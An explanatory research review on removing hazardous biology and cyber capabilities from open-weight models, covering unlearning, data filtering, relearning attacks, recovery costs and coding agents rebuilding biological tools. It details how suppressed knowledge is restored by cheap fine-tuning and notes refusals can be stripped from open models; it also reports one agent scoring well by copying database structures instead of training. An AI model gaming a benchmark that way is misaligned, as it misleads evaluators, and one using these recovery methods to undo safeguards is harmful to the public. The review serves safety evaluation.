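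Fan and colleagues tested twelve unlearning methods by retraining the models on text from the forget set and, separately, on unrelated tasks. The forget-set text restored more hazardous knowledge, though some of that may be new learning, since the text covered the subject itself. The methods also ranked differently in the two tests. NPO and its relatives generally held up better than RMU against training on the forget set, while RMU did better than NPO on multiple-choice questions after unrelated training. A developer who runs only one of the tests could therefore pick the wrong method.

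### Unlearning methods that nearly pass

By 2026 some methods were close to passing the retraining test. Xiao and colleagues ran it on Llama-3.1-8B, which originally scored 64.0% on their biology questions. RMU lowered the score to 26.7%, but retraining raised it to 49.8%. With their best combination, the score was 22.8% after unlearning and 26.4% after retraining, which is about the score expected from guessing, and the MMLU score fell by less than a point. On questions about the years of historical events, the same combination scored 25.9% after unlearning and 30.9% after retraining, compared with 68.4% for the original model.

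Most of the improvement on biology came from the existing technique for filtering weight updates, which Sondej and Yang proposed in 2025. With the same unlearning loss, the score after retraining returned to 58.8% without filtering but was 29.7% with it. The addition by Xiao and colleagues lowered the score by another three points.

This is a big change from the 88% that Deeb and Roger found, but the facts may still be in the model. The method avoids changes that many facts share, so it may have hidden the facts one by one, which the retraining test can miss.

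An attacker who doesn't already know the facts might be unable to recover them, whether they were removed or only hidden. Deeb and Roger concede that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach, but they consider removal the better target because researchers have often overestimated how well information was hidden.

### Training a new network on the outputs

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed how much a model can hide behind perfect behaviour. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model on the English half alone. The second model stands for ideal removal, since it never learned Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

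$$\sum_y p_T(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{p_T(y \mid x)}{p_S(y \mid x)},$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that the teacher (here the English-only model) and the student (the model in training) give to the next token $y$ after the text $x$. The sum is zero when the two agree exactly.

The loss fell almost to zero, so the student's predictions were nearly indistinguishable from those of its teacher, a model that had never seen Korean. But when the researchers fine-tuned both on Korean, the student learned it much faster. A second student, which started from random weights and copied the same teacher, learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher did. The same happened with arithmetic, where the models were supposed to keep addition and subtraction and lose multiplication and division. The two students learned at different speeds because they had started from different weights, and no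 test of their outputs at release could have told them apart.

This suggests a way to turn suppression into something closer to removal. A developer unlearns the subject and then trains a network with random weights to copy the unlearned model's outputs, which is called distillation. Knowledge that is hidden in the old weights but doesn't show in the outputs isn't passed on. Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods, including RMU. In every case the copy relearned the subject more slowly than the unlearned model had, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation works less well if unlearning has damaged the model being copied. RMU left one model with only 62% accuracy on the arithmetic it should have kept, and the copy of that model resisted relearning less than the other copies did.

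Training a network from scratch is expensive, so they also tried starting from a damaged version of the unlearned model. They call this method UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). The starting weights are

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to give up. With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 1 the network starts afresh. The damaged network then copies the unlearned model until it has regained at least 95% of that model's performance on what it should keep, or has gone through the pretraining data once. More damage made relearning slower but also took more computing to repair.

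At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much compute as the retraining. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering requires a decision about every document. A developer who already has a finished model can therefore save compute and labeling by using UNDO instead of starting again, and can keep the original available for vetted users. A developer who hasn't started pretraining gains much less, because filtering takes few extra resources at that stage.

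The evidence for larger models and hazardous subjects is thinner. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B and tested it against seven kinds of relearning on WMDP biology and cybersecurity. UNDO made both RMU and another unlearning method more resistant to relearning, but it lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, and some rival methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers blame insufficient training, since the copying stage used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's pretraining. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that more training would solve the problem. UNDO looks most practical for developers who already distil large models into smaller ones, since they could unlearn the subject in the large model first at little extra cost.

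### Absence of information and speed of relearning

All of this work assumes that a model that has truly lost a subject will relearn it slowly. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, arguing that the amount of information in a released model can't by itself guarantee anything about how quickly the model will relearn the subject.

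One of their examples is a model with a single parameter $\theta$, which is also its output. A hazardous training example has an answer $Y$ that is either $+1$ or $-1$, and all the other examples have the answer 0. Training starts at $\theta = 0$, and each example moves $\theta$ a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards its own answer. If $k$ harmless examples follow the hazardous one, the result is

$$\theta = \eta\,(1-\eta)^{k}\, Y.$$

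With $\eta = 0.5$ and four examples in total, $\theta$ ends at $0.5Y$ if the hazardous example comes last. If it comes first, the three harmless examples shrink $\theta$ to $0.0625Y$. In both cases $\theta$ contains the same information about $Y$, because its sign determines $Y$.

Now suppose that an attacker fine-tunes on the hazardous example, that each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap, and that the attack succeeds once $\theta$ is within 0.2 of $Y$.

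| Model | $\theta$ at release | Information about $Y$ | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous example last | $0.5Y$ | complete | 9 |
| Hazardous example first | $0.0625Y$ | complete | 15 |
| Never saw the hazardous example | 0 | none | 16 |

The second model still holds the whole answer but recovers almost as slowly as the third, which holds none of it. Researchers who compared only recovery times, as the tests against filtered models do, would conclude that the second model had lost nearly everything. SGTM took about as long to recover as a filtered model. By this argument, that is good evidence that it resists recovery, but it doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

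Rosati and colleagues saw a similar effect of training order in a language model with 160 million parameters. The later a task had appeared in training, the faster the model tended to recover it afterwards. They did not measure how much information the models held.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. In another of their examples, the input $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the right answer is $X$ itself, and the model outputs $aX$ with $a = 0$. The output is always zero, so it contains no information about the answer. A single training step of size 1 sets $a$ to 1, and the model is then right every time. One step is enough because the input already contains the answer, and training only has to connect the input to the output. Something like this may explain why the filtered protein models were so easy to restore.

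A slight change to this model shows that how a capability was removed can affect whether training restores it. Let the output be $abX$, where $a$ and $b$ are adjustable parameters. With $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, one step is again enough. With both at zero, ordinary gradient training never changes either one, because each parameter's gradient is multiplied by the other parameter. Both versions output zero and hold no information about the answer, so an unlearning method could reach either one and look equally successful.

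These toy models are simpler than any language model. The paper also reports that, in short tests on the 6.9-billion-parameter models from *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered model's measured advantage over the unfiltered one could be erased or even reversed without changing either model's outputs. The paper suggests that, after accounting for this, filtering may add little or no tamper resistance.

That goes further than the tests can support. The researchers did only three runs per condition, using a single training algorithm and multiple-choice questions. Each run had fewer than 300 training updates, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had continued for up to 10,000 steps. Nobody has checked whether an advantage that disappears early in training might reappear later. The questions came from the full WMDP biology set, which Deeb and Roger had considered unsuitable for retraining tests because some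 of its questions rely on the same information. Part of a filtered model's improvement on new questions could therefore come from overlap with the ones it trained on. Rosati and colleagues take a milder position in their discussion, where they say that filtering and unlearning may well slow an attack, but that the absence of information is not enough to guarantee that they will.

Defenders of filtering can accept that and still argue that the attacker needs the missing data. In both toy examples, the attacker trains on the right answers. An attacker who doesn't have those answers can't get them from a model that never learned them, however fast it learns, but a model that only hides them may output them after training on something harmless. This argument is strong only when the missing text is hard to find, and viral protein sequences are not hard to find.

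## What recovery costs and whom the cost stops

Restoring a missing capability takes suitable text, the computing to train on it, and the skill to run the training. Computing is the easiest of these to measure, but researchers have reported it in steps, tokens, minutes and dollars, which can make comparisons misleading. The longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues ran for 10,000 steps, while undoing SGTM took 350. Each step of the second attack processed about 17 times as much text, so the first attack used less than twice as many tokens.

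### From tokens to dollars

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass needs about twice as many operations, because it computes how the loss depends on each layer's inputs as well as on its weights. For a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens of training text, the total is

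$$C \approx 6ND.$$

In a mixture-of-experts model, $N$ counts only the parameters active for a token. The formula omits part of the computation in attention, which Maiwald and colleagues add separately. This part is a small share of the total in large models.

They convert operations into hours on an H100, a processor common in AI data centres, which can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second at the usual precision. Real training runs reach only part of that speed. Maiwald and colleagues assume 34% and a rental price of $4 an hour, so one hour buys

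$$0.34 \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 3600 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{18}$$

operations. A billion billion operations is called an exaFLOP, and at these rates one costs about $3.30.

The longest *Deep Ignorance* attack trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens:

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.05 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.26 \times 10^{19}.$$

That is 12.6 exaFLOP, or about ten hours and $42. Maiwald and colleagues instead used the hours that the original researchers had reported on a newer, more expensive processor, and got $50. The two estimates are reassuringly close, but they don't establish what a full recovery costs, because Maiwald and colleagues treat 305 million tokens as the amount needed to recover the lost performance, while O'Brien and colleagues describe it as an amount of training that the filtered models resisted.

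Shilov and colleagues needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the knowledge that SGTM had removed from a model with 254 million parameters. By the same formula, that takes about seven minutes and costs 46 cents. Undoing RMU took 13 million tokens, which takes one minute and costs 7 cents. These figures exclude the general text that made up half of the text in each attack. Including it doubles the costs and raises the times to 14 minutes for SGTM and 2 minutes for RMU.

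SGTM's sevenfold advantage over RMU amounts to a few minutes of rented computing time on the tiny model tested. If the token counts stayed the same in a model with 6.9 billion parameters, recovery would cost about $13 with SGTM and $2 with RMU. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering has a tenfold advantage over other safeguards, but recovery still costs only roughly $42, compared with $4 or less for the others. A developer can use these ratios to choose between two methods, but can't tell from them whether the better one would stop anybody.

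### The results on one scale

The table applies the same prices to the main recovery experiments. For the Wikipedia tests, it counts only the biology text.

| Safeguard and subject | Parameters | Text used for training | Tokens | Share of pretraining compute | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, Wikipedia biology | 254M | Ordinary biology | 13M | 0.35% | $0.07 | Full recovery |
| Weak filter, Wikipedia biology | 254M | Ordinary biology | 85M | 2.3% | $0.43 | Full recovery |
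| SGTM or strict filter, Wikipedia biology | 254M | Ordinary biology | 92M | 2.5% | $0.46 | Full recovery |
| GRAM, four subjects | 800M | Text on the removed subjects, mostly dual-use | 0.5M | 0.003% | Under $0.01 per pass | Limited recovery |
| Filter, viral proteins | 650M | The withheld viral proteins | 920M–1.05B | 0.3% | $14–15 | Full recovery |
| Filter, viral proteins | 3B | The withheld viral proteins | 790M–1.31B | 0.25–0.42% | $47–79 | Full recovery |
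| Filter, hazardous biology | 6.9B | Text related to biological threats | 305M | 0.06% | $42 | Longest run tested |
| REX without its added experts, hazardous biology | 35B (3B active) | General instructions, no life science | 250M | Unknown | $15 | Partial recovery |
| RMU, hazardous biology | 35B (3B active) | General instructions, no life science | 250M | Unknown | $15 | Nearly full recovery |

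The rows can't be ranked against each other because the tests measured different things. The GRAM test by Roland and colleagues stopped at a small, fixed amount of text, so it doesn't show what full recovery would require. The last two rows, from Jin and colleagues, show the resources used in a routine adaptation that happened to bring knowledge back. A deliberate attacker might need fewer resources to recover as much.

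The Wikipedia tests used text on the removed subject, but the subject was harmless and the text is free to download. Only the protein study, *Deep Ignorance* and most of the GRAM test used training material close to what a real attacker would want. Even in those tests, costs varied widely around the average. For the 650-million-parameter protein model, regaining performance on viruses that appear on official biosecurity lists cost about $4 to $6, well under half the figure in the table.

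The prices also cover only a single, efficient run that succeeds. A program that used the processor at 10% of its peak speed would more than triple every cost, and an attacker may need several attempts. The automated search in TamperBench, for example, tried 40 configurations for each attack. Forty runs of the *Deep Ignorance* attack would cost about $1,700, which is still less than many people spend on a computer.

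### Whether larger models cost more to restore

Recovering a removed capability takes more compute, in absolute terms, as models get larger. Part of this increase would occur even if the attacker needed no extra text, because each token requires more operations in a larger model.

The protein models also needed more text to recover as they grew, at least up to a point. Models with 35 million parameters or fewer had recovered by the first check, after 131 million tokens. The model with 150 million parameters took between 262 and 393 million tokens, and the one with 650 million took roughly a billion. Because Maiwald and colleagues gave all their models the same amount of pretraining text, the share needed for recovery also rose. The evidence for a further increase in the largest model is weaker, because they checked it at only four points and its range of 790 million to 1.31 billion tokens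 includes the whole range for the next size down.

Rathi and Radford found the opposite in their GPT-2 models, where the share fell with size. This may be because the share is relative to the amount of pretraining text. If larger models get more pretraining text, the share can fall even though recovery takes more text. Suppose a small model trains on 1 billion tokens and needs 10 million to recover, while a large one trains on 36 billion and needs 180 million. The large model needs 18 times as much text to recover, but its share is 0.5% instead of 1%. The two studies also differ in the kind of data and in how they filtered it, so this may not be the whole explanation.

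The disagreement leads to very different predictions for larger models. At the prices above, pretraining an ordinary model with 100 billion parameters, all of them active, on 15 trillion tokens would cost about $30 million. If recovery took 305 million tokens, as in the *Deep Ignorance* attack, it would cost about $600. If it instead took the same share of pretraining tokens as in that attack, it would need 8.3 billion tokens and cost about $16,500. If that share grew with model size, as in the protein models, recovery would cost even more.

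Maiwald and colleagues suggest that cost could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Money alone seems unlikely to be one until models are far larger than this one, because a small company could afford $16,500. Collecting 8.3 billion tokens of text on a hazardous subject would be harder. An attacker could train on a smaller collection repeatedly, but nobody has tested how well that works at this scale.

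A larger mixture-of-experts model doesn't necessarily take more computation to train, because the number of operations depends only on the active parameters. gpt-oss-120b uses only 5.1 billion parameters for each token, so a 305-million-token run would take fewer operations than it did in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Memory still depends on the total size, because training usually keeps about 16 bytes for every parameter, active or not. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 16 terabytes, which would fill 200 H100s. Training only a small adapter needs far less.

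In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning such models takes computing power and expertise. They work at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese model developer. Renting 200 processors at $4 an hour each costs only $800 an hour, so the harder part is probably getting them to train one model together.

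### How hard the missing text is to find

The amount of text an attacker needs depends heavily on how the developer removed the capability. Doshi and Stickland restored unlearned knowledge with 20 minutes of training on ordinary web text, which would cost a little over a dollar. If the developer instead filtered the training data or deleted the hazardous parts of the model, the attacker has to supply text about the hazardous subject.

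SGTM's advantage over RMU looks more substantial when measured in text than in minutes. At about three quarters of a word per token and 80,000 words per book, SGTM's 92 million tokens equal more than 850 books, and RMU's 13 million equal about 120. Either amount of ordinary biology text can be downloaded quickly. For a subject with little public text, finding the larger amount could take months or prove impossible.

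The cost estimates leave out this work, which Maiwald and colleagues consider reasonable for protein models but perhaps not for other kinds of data. The WMDP datasets and questions cost $200,000 to make. That figure is only a loose guide, since an attacker doesn't need test questions, but it is almost 5,000 times the computing cost of the longest *Deep Ignorance* attack.

Permitted data can sometimes partly replace the missing data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its average correlation with measured mutation effects in viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model before any such training. On a separate set of viral proteins, the same training closed only 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed 0.091 ahead.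 An attacker who only wants the performance the unfiltered model had at release may therefore recover much of it without any of the withheld data.

Other results from the study are more encouraging for efforts to control access to data. The models relied on examples from a virus family to get good at predicting its protein sequences, and did not readily learn this from other families. If a family's sequences were hard to get, recovering the capability for that family would probably be hard too.

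An attacker may not even need to train the model, because filtered models can use hazardous information given in the prompt, and O'Brien and colleagues expect they could also use it from a search tool. This takes almost no computing and requires one relevant document instead of hundreds of books. Maiwald and colleagues raise a similar concern about protein models that look up related sequences while running, though the team did not test any such models. The attacker still has to know which document to look for. Someone without training in the subject may not know, whereas a model that had learned the subject could help them find the right question to ask.

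### Coding agents and the skill barrier

Until recently, fine-tuning a model required some experience with machine learning. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs on their own, may be removing that requirement. The clearest evidence comes from *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study in which AISI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, asked four agents to rebuild biological AI tools from descriptions in published papers.

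Each agent worked without internet access and had 12 hours on one modest graphics processor. It received training data and either the paper's abstract or its full text. The researchers chose three tools of increasing complexity:

- a commercial program for designing molecules, whose code and weights have never been public and which the paper doesn't name
- ProteinMPNN, which proposes an amino-acid sequence for a protein of a given shape
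- RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures, and which the researchers tested only on its simplest task

The table shows each rebuilt tool's score on one main measure as a percentage of the original tool's score, averaged over three attempts.

| Agent | Molecule designer: abstract, full paper | ProteinMPNN: abstract, full paper | RFdiffusion3: abstract, full paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.6, 100.7 | 101.0, 109.5 | 19.6, 22.8 |
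| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.8, 99.5 | 82.1, 90.5 | Copied known structures |
| Kimi K3 | 100.7, 99.2 | 87.1, 92.0 | 0, 0 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 100.5, 99.9 | 67.9, 76.7 | 2.1, 18.2 |

An attempt cost $13 to $31 on average, including the agent's fees. ProteinMPNN's official training code reached 89% of the published performance when the researchers ran it for the same 12 hours, so several agents did better than the original code in that time. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T are open-weight models, so an attacker could remove their refusals. A fifth model, Claude Fable 5, refused the task.

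No agent clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100%, but only by returning structures from a public database instead of training a model. Claude Opus 5's best attempts scored about 60%, but almost all the proteins they produced lacked a type of folding common in natural proteins. The official code scored zero when given the same 12 hours, so the time limit may have held the agents back as much as their ability did.

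An agent could score high without recreating a whole tool. The molecule designer was scored on the share of its outputs that were chemically valid, which is easy to achieve, and the agents knew the measure in advance and could concentrate on it alone. They may also have remembered published code. An automated check found signs of this in 17 of 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, but in only 3 of 24 at the molecule designer.

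Even so, this is fairly strong evidence that skill is becoming a weak barrier. Rebuilding a tool from a paper requires designing the model, processing the data and training from scratch. Fine-tuning a downloaded model skips the design and most of the training, so it should usually be easier, although Muthupandiyan and colleagues didn't test this. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, warn that agents could help people get around safeguards by modifying existing biological models or building harmful ones.

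Withholding technical details may not help much either. Access to the full paper instead of the abstract raised the average ProteinMPNN score only from 84.5% to 92.2%. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) notes that rebuilding a closed tool from limited public information could undermine safeguards against its misuse.

The researchers supplied the data, so the study doesn't show how well agents can find it. They see their results as a reason to study data controls further, which fits the costs above. If computing costs tens of dollars and an agent can provide much of the skill, access to the right text is the main remaining obstacle.

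### One recovered copy

All these estimates apply to the first person who restores a capability. That person can upload the result, and everyone who downloads it gets the capability without paying for the computing, finding the text or knowing how to train a model. Tse and colleagues point out that a single modification can give many users a model with weakened safeguards.

This makes the average downloader's ability a poor measure of protection. If a million people download a restricted model and only ten can restore the missing subject, the safeguard stops almost everyone until one of the ten publishes a restored copy. People planning an attack have good reason to keep their version private, and those with rare hazardous data may be reluctant to draw attention to it. A researcher who wants to demonstrate a weakness or a hobbyist who objects to restrictions might publish, though Maiwald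 and colleagues withheld their recovered models, the filtered-out data and the fine-tuning code.

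## Can hazardous capabilities be separated from useful ones?

A developer could make a removed capability very hard to recover and still have a model not worth releasing, if removing virology also removed medicine. How likely that is depends on whether the hazardous capability rests mainly on facts and protocols, which a developer can leave out, or on skills such as reasoning, coding or planning, which have both good and bad uses. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which sets out how the company decides whether to publish its models, makes a similar distinction. It suggests that dangerous capabilities that depend on specialized knowledge might be reduced, but treats even that as an open research question.

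### The argument for removing knowledge but not skill

The case for treating the two differently has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Removal is worthwhile only if hazardous uses need the missing part and most legitimate uses don't.
2. Hazardous facts meet this condition, because few documents contain them and few other tasks need them.
3. Skills fail it, because the ability that writes an attack also repairs software.
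4. Misuse of biology depends mainly on facts and protocols, while hacking depends mainly on skill.
5. So removal suits biology and doesn't suit cybersecurity.

Factual knowledge meets the opening condition less neatly than the argument needs, though the condition itself seems reasonable. When Orgad and colleagues pruned a model's knowledge of trivia, an unrelated ability also declined. Many facts that matter to a virologist also appear in ordinary medical texts. However, O'Brien and colleagues filtered out much of the biology that WMDP tests with hardly any loss elsewhere, which is fairly good evidence that some hazardous knowledge can be removed on its own.

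In the pruning experiments, skills could be removed more cleanly than facts. Siam and colleagues nearly eliminated a model's ability to do mathematics or write code by deleting 5% of its MLP neurons, and the model could still hold a conversation. So a network can keep a skill in fairly separate parts. But the developer wants to keep the skill, because a model that can't write code is of little use to programmers as well as hackers. The premise about skill therefore holds for what people do with a skill, but not for where the network stores it.

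The split between biology and hacking is also rough. Making a pathogen takes general skills such as planning and troubleshooting, and hacking takes specialist knowledge. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that good hacking agents can be harder to train than other agents, because the data are unusual and of uncertain quality, and most agents haven't learned the specialist tools. If that is right, the developer of a coding model could leave out hacking data and training on those tools.

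### What a model loses along with biology

The most detailed figures on collateral loss in large models come from REX, the method that moves hazardous knowledge into removable experts. Jin and colleagues split MMLU into the subjects close to the target and all the rest. For biology, the close subjects were ten biology and health subjects, which made up 15% of the questions. Just before post-training, scores had fallen by 20 to 22 points on these ten subjects and by 1 to 3 points on the rest, so the ten accounted for 57% to 75% of the total decline.

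Post-training recovered some of the loss. The table compares each original model with the final public version.

| Removed subject and model | WMDP: original, public | Neighbouring subjects: original, public | Other subjects: original, public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Qwen3.5 | 83.2, 42.8 | 86.9, 72.8 | 81.7, 79.7 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 78.9, 41.3 | 81.5, 66.5 | 73.1, 71.2 |
| Biology, Intern-S2 | 83.4, 55.0 | 88.7, 76.8 | 84.4, 83.5 |
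| Cybersecurity, Qwen3.5 | 57.6, 27.3 | 81.8, 65.3 | 82.5, 81.8 |
| Cybersecurity, Gemma 4 | 50.8, 34.0 | 69.7, 59.2 | 74.5, 73.8 |
| Cybersecurity, Intern-S2 | 58.9, 29.8 | 87.4, 77.4 | 85.0, 84.2 |

For every 10 points that REX took off the WMDP biology score, the neighbouring subjects lost about 4. For cybersecurity, where the neighbours are MMLU's four computer-science subjects, they lost between 3 and 6 for every 10. The overall MMLU score barely reflects this loss, because those four subjects make up only 3% of the test. Qwen3.5 lost 16.5 points on them but only about one point overall.

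The neighbouring subjects include virology and computer security, where lower scores are partly the aim, so not all of this drop is damage. Jin and colleagues don't report a separate score for each subject, so a hospital considering the public model couldn't tell from their results how much clinical knowledge the model has lost.

RMU looks far more selective at first. On Intern-S2, the RMU cleanup that REX uses, applied alone, lowered the WMDP biology score from 83.4% to 33.3%, while the score on neighbouring subjects fell only from 88.7% to 85.8%. But ordinary fine-tuning then reversed nearly all of the WMDP drop. Jin and colleagues conclude that RMU had suppressed answers to the benchmark and left the surrounding knowledge in place. If so, some collateral loss is a sign that knowledge has been removed, but not a reliable one. On Gemma 4, RMU alone cut the score on neighbouring subjects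 to 60.4%, about as far as REX did, and fine-tuning still restored most of the lost WMDP score.

Some of the loss may also be avoidable. In the Wikipedia experiment with SGTM, the strict filter removed barely more biology than the weak one but did far more damage to neighbouring subjects.

Removing knowledge can also hurt a general skill. When Jin and colleagues deleted the cybersecurity experts from Gemma 4 after the cleanup, the model lost 9.5 points on both WMDP and school-level mathematics. In the other two models, mathematics dropped by about a point or less. General post-training restored most of Gemma's mathematical skill without bringing back much of the removed knowledge. The public version scored only 1.5 points below the original in mathematics, while its WMDP score had risen by less than 5 points.

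### Offensive ability without offensive training

Cybersecurity is the hard case because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) pairs offensive abilities with their defensive counterparts, matching writing malware with building security tools and hiding from detection with spotting intruders. A single task can also include both offensive and defensive work. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of 430 tasks from vulnerable software, divides each task into analysing a flaw, writing a proof of concept that demonstrates it, and writing an exploit that uses it to gain, for example, unauthorized access. A defender needs the analysis and often the proof of concept. All three draw on knowledge of the same program and flaw, so leaving out a subject doesn't separate them.

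A developer might still hope to produce a model that programs well but is poor at cyberattacks by leaving out offensive training. Whether this works depends on how much offensive ability follows from general coding ability, and the evidence on that is mixed.

In 2025, specialized training seemed to add little. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b for cybersecurity, as an attacker might, and it performed about as well as o3, one of the company's general models. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws emerged without explicit training, from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The same improvements made the model better at patching flaws.

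Beren Millidge, writing as an outsider, disputes this in *Thoughts on Claude Mythos* (2026). Millidge attributes the jump to specialized reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks that a program can check automatically, rather than to general scaling. If so, a developer could leave out that practice. But Millidge also expects open-source developers to copy these training methods, and someone with the weights could then do the missing training themselves.

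Anthropic's later models come closest to testing whether this separation is possible. According to The Decoder, the company experimented with reducing some cyber abilities while training Claude Opus 4.7. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the resulting model as similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability but more capable overall. Anthropic avoided training the next two models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, on cyber tasks altogether, according to a company announcement quoted by Simon Willison. Their cyber skills still improved. With its safeguards off, Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most of Anthropic's cyber tests, and Opus 5 came close to the restricted Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities.

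However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 puts the model substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting vulnerabilities, although it matched or beat Mythos 5 on many general tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* also reports leading results on coding, so general coding ability can't fully explain skill at exploitation. The gap could come from Anthropic's choice to avoid training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, or from some other difference between the models. To find out, Anthropic would have to train the same model with and without those tasks.

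The gap between finding flaws and exploiting them may not last, either. Opus 4.6 was also much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. In one test on known browser flaws, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, announced soon afterwards, did so 181 times. If a developer publishes a model's weights because it can't yet exploit the flaws it finds, other people might close that gap with further training.

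The developer of a hosted model can allow some parts of a task and block others. SecurityWeek reported that Opus 5's safeguards let users look for flaws in source code but block exploit generation and penetration testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the same general approach, but it doesn't carry over to a model whose weights users download.

### Few tests on real hacking

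Researchers have hardly tested the removal methods on real hacking tasks. Jin and colleagues measured cybersecurity only with WMDP's multiple-choice questions, and their tests of general ability did not include coding. Roland and colleagues judged GRAM's cybersecurity module by how well the model predicted cybersecurity text. A developer can't tell from either result whether the restricted variant can still break into a computer or write a program.

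Capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver typically has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text, could be used to measure what a removal method achieved. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models on more than 100 of them. A researcher would have to give the challenges to both the restricted variant and an otherwise identical unrestricted model, since a low score on its own could mean that the model was weak in general.

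Tests of refusal have a related problem. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) separates requests for working malicious code from requests for an explanation, and notes that earlier benchmarks had not made this their main division. When the two are mixed, a single refusal rate averages over both kinds of request. WMDP's cybersecurity questions test knowledge, but a model that has forgotten the name of an attack technique may still be able to carry it out after reading the target program's source code.

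### Working out what was deleted

A model that keeps its general skills may be able to replace the knowledge it lost, most simply when a user supplies the text. The filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* answered questions well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. This is hardly a defect, because a useful model should be able to read an unfamiliar paper and use it.

A user can supply only a limited amount of text this way. GRAM's virology text came to about 40 million tokens, nearly 80 times the 512,000 that Beam, a mixture-of-experts model, was trained to handle at once (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). A user who knows which protocol is missing can paste it in, but one who needs a whole field's background has to rely on the model to search for the right pieces.

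The other way a model could recover the missing knowledge is by reasoning. None of the removal experiments in the preceding sections tested this directly, so the argument here is about what reasoning could supply in principle. Deeb and Roger's definition of removal covers only facts that nobody could guess. The outcome of a particular laboratory experiment is close to that kind of fact, but a model that still knows well-known chemistry may be able to work out its consequences even after they have been removed.

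Cybersecurity is an extreme case because the most hazardous knowledge is often something the model produces while it works. Mythos Preview found software flaws that nobody had reported before. Carlini and colleagues note that the model couldn't have recalled these flaws from memory, since they weren't in its training data. For the same reason, filtering that data couldn't have removed them.

Biology is better protected, but not completely. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned filtered protein models on measurements from non-viral proteins, and the models became better at predicting mutations in viral ones. Experimental facts that look arbitrary can be partly predictable from related facts.

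Removal should become less effective in both fields as models improve, because a larger restricted model still knows more about the removed subject than a smaller one does, as the GRAM experiments showed. Longer reasoning may have a similar effect. When AISI tested Mythos Preview on simulated networks, performance kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and the institute expected further gains beyond it. A restricted variant that fails in a short attempt might succeed in a longer one, so a developer should test it with about as much computing as an attacker could afford.

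### What a low WMDP score shows

A falling WMDP score is evidence that a model has become worse at something, but it is harder to establish what. Fan and colleagues compared two unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that scored almost the same on WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions, 27% with RMU and 28% with NPO. The RMU version nevertheless answered open-ended questions correctly far more often.

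To find the cause, they examined the scores each model assigned to the letters A to D before choosing. In the example they examined, NPO had pushed all four scores down to a similar low level, and the model tended to write meaningless text instead. RMU had mostly changed the order of the four. The wrong letter doesn't show that the knowledge is absent in either case. The NPO model's failure on open questions doesn't prove deeper forgetting either, because a model that answers in gibberish gets every question wrong.

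Other methods removed fewer of the right answers. After ELM, which trains the model to respond like a novice, the model still gave the right answer in 38% of replies, and after DPO it did so in 24%. When Fan and colleagues repeated the grading with two other judge models, the percentages shifted by a few points, but the broad differences between the methods held.

Multiple-choice tests can also overstate what a model knows. A model can score fairly well on WMDP biology by always picking the longest answer. In the REX experiments, the hazardous training text came from the same project as the test questions, so success on WMDP may partly reflect how closely the two match, and be weaker evidence about hazardous material written in another style.

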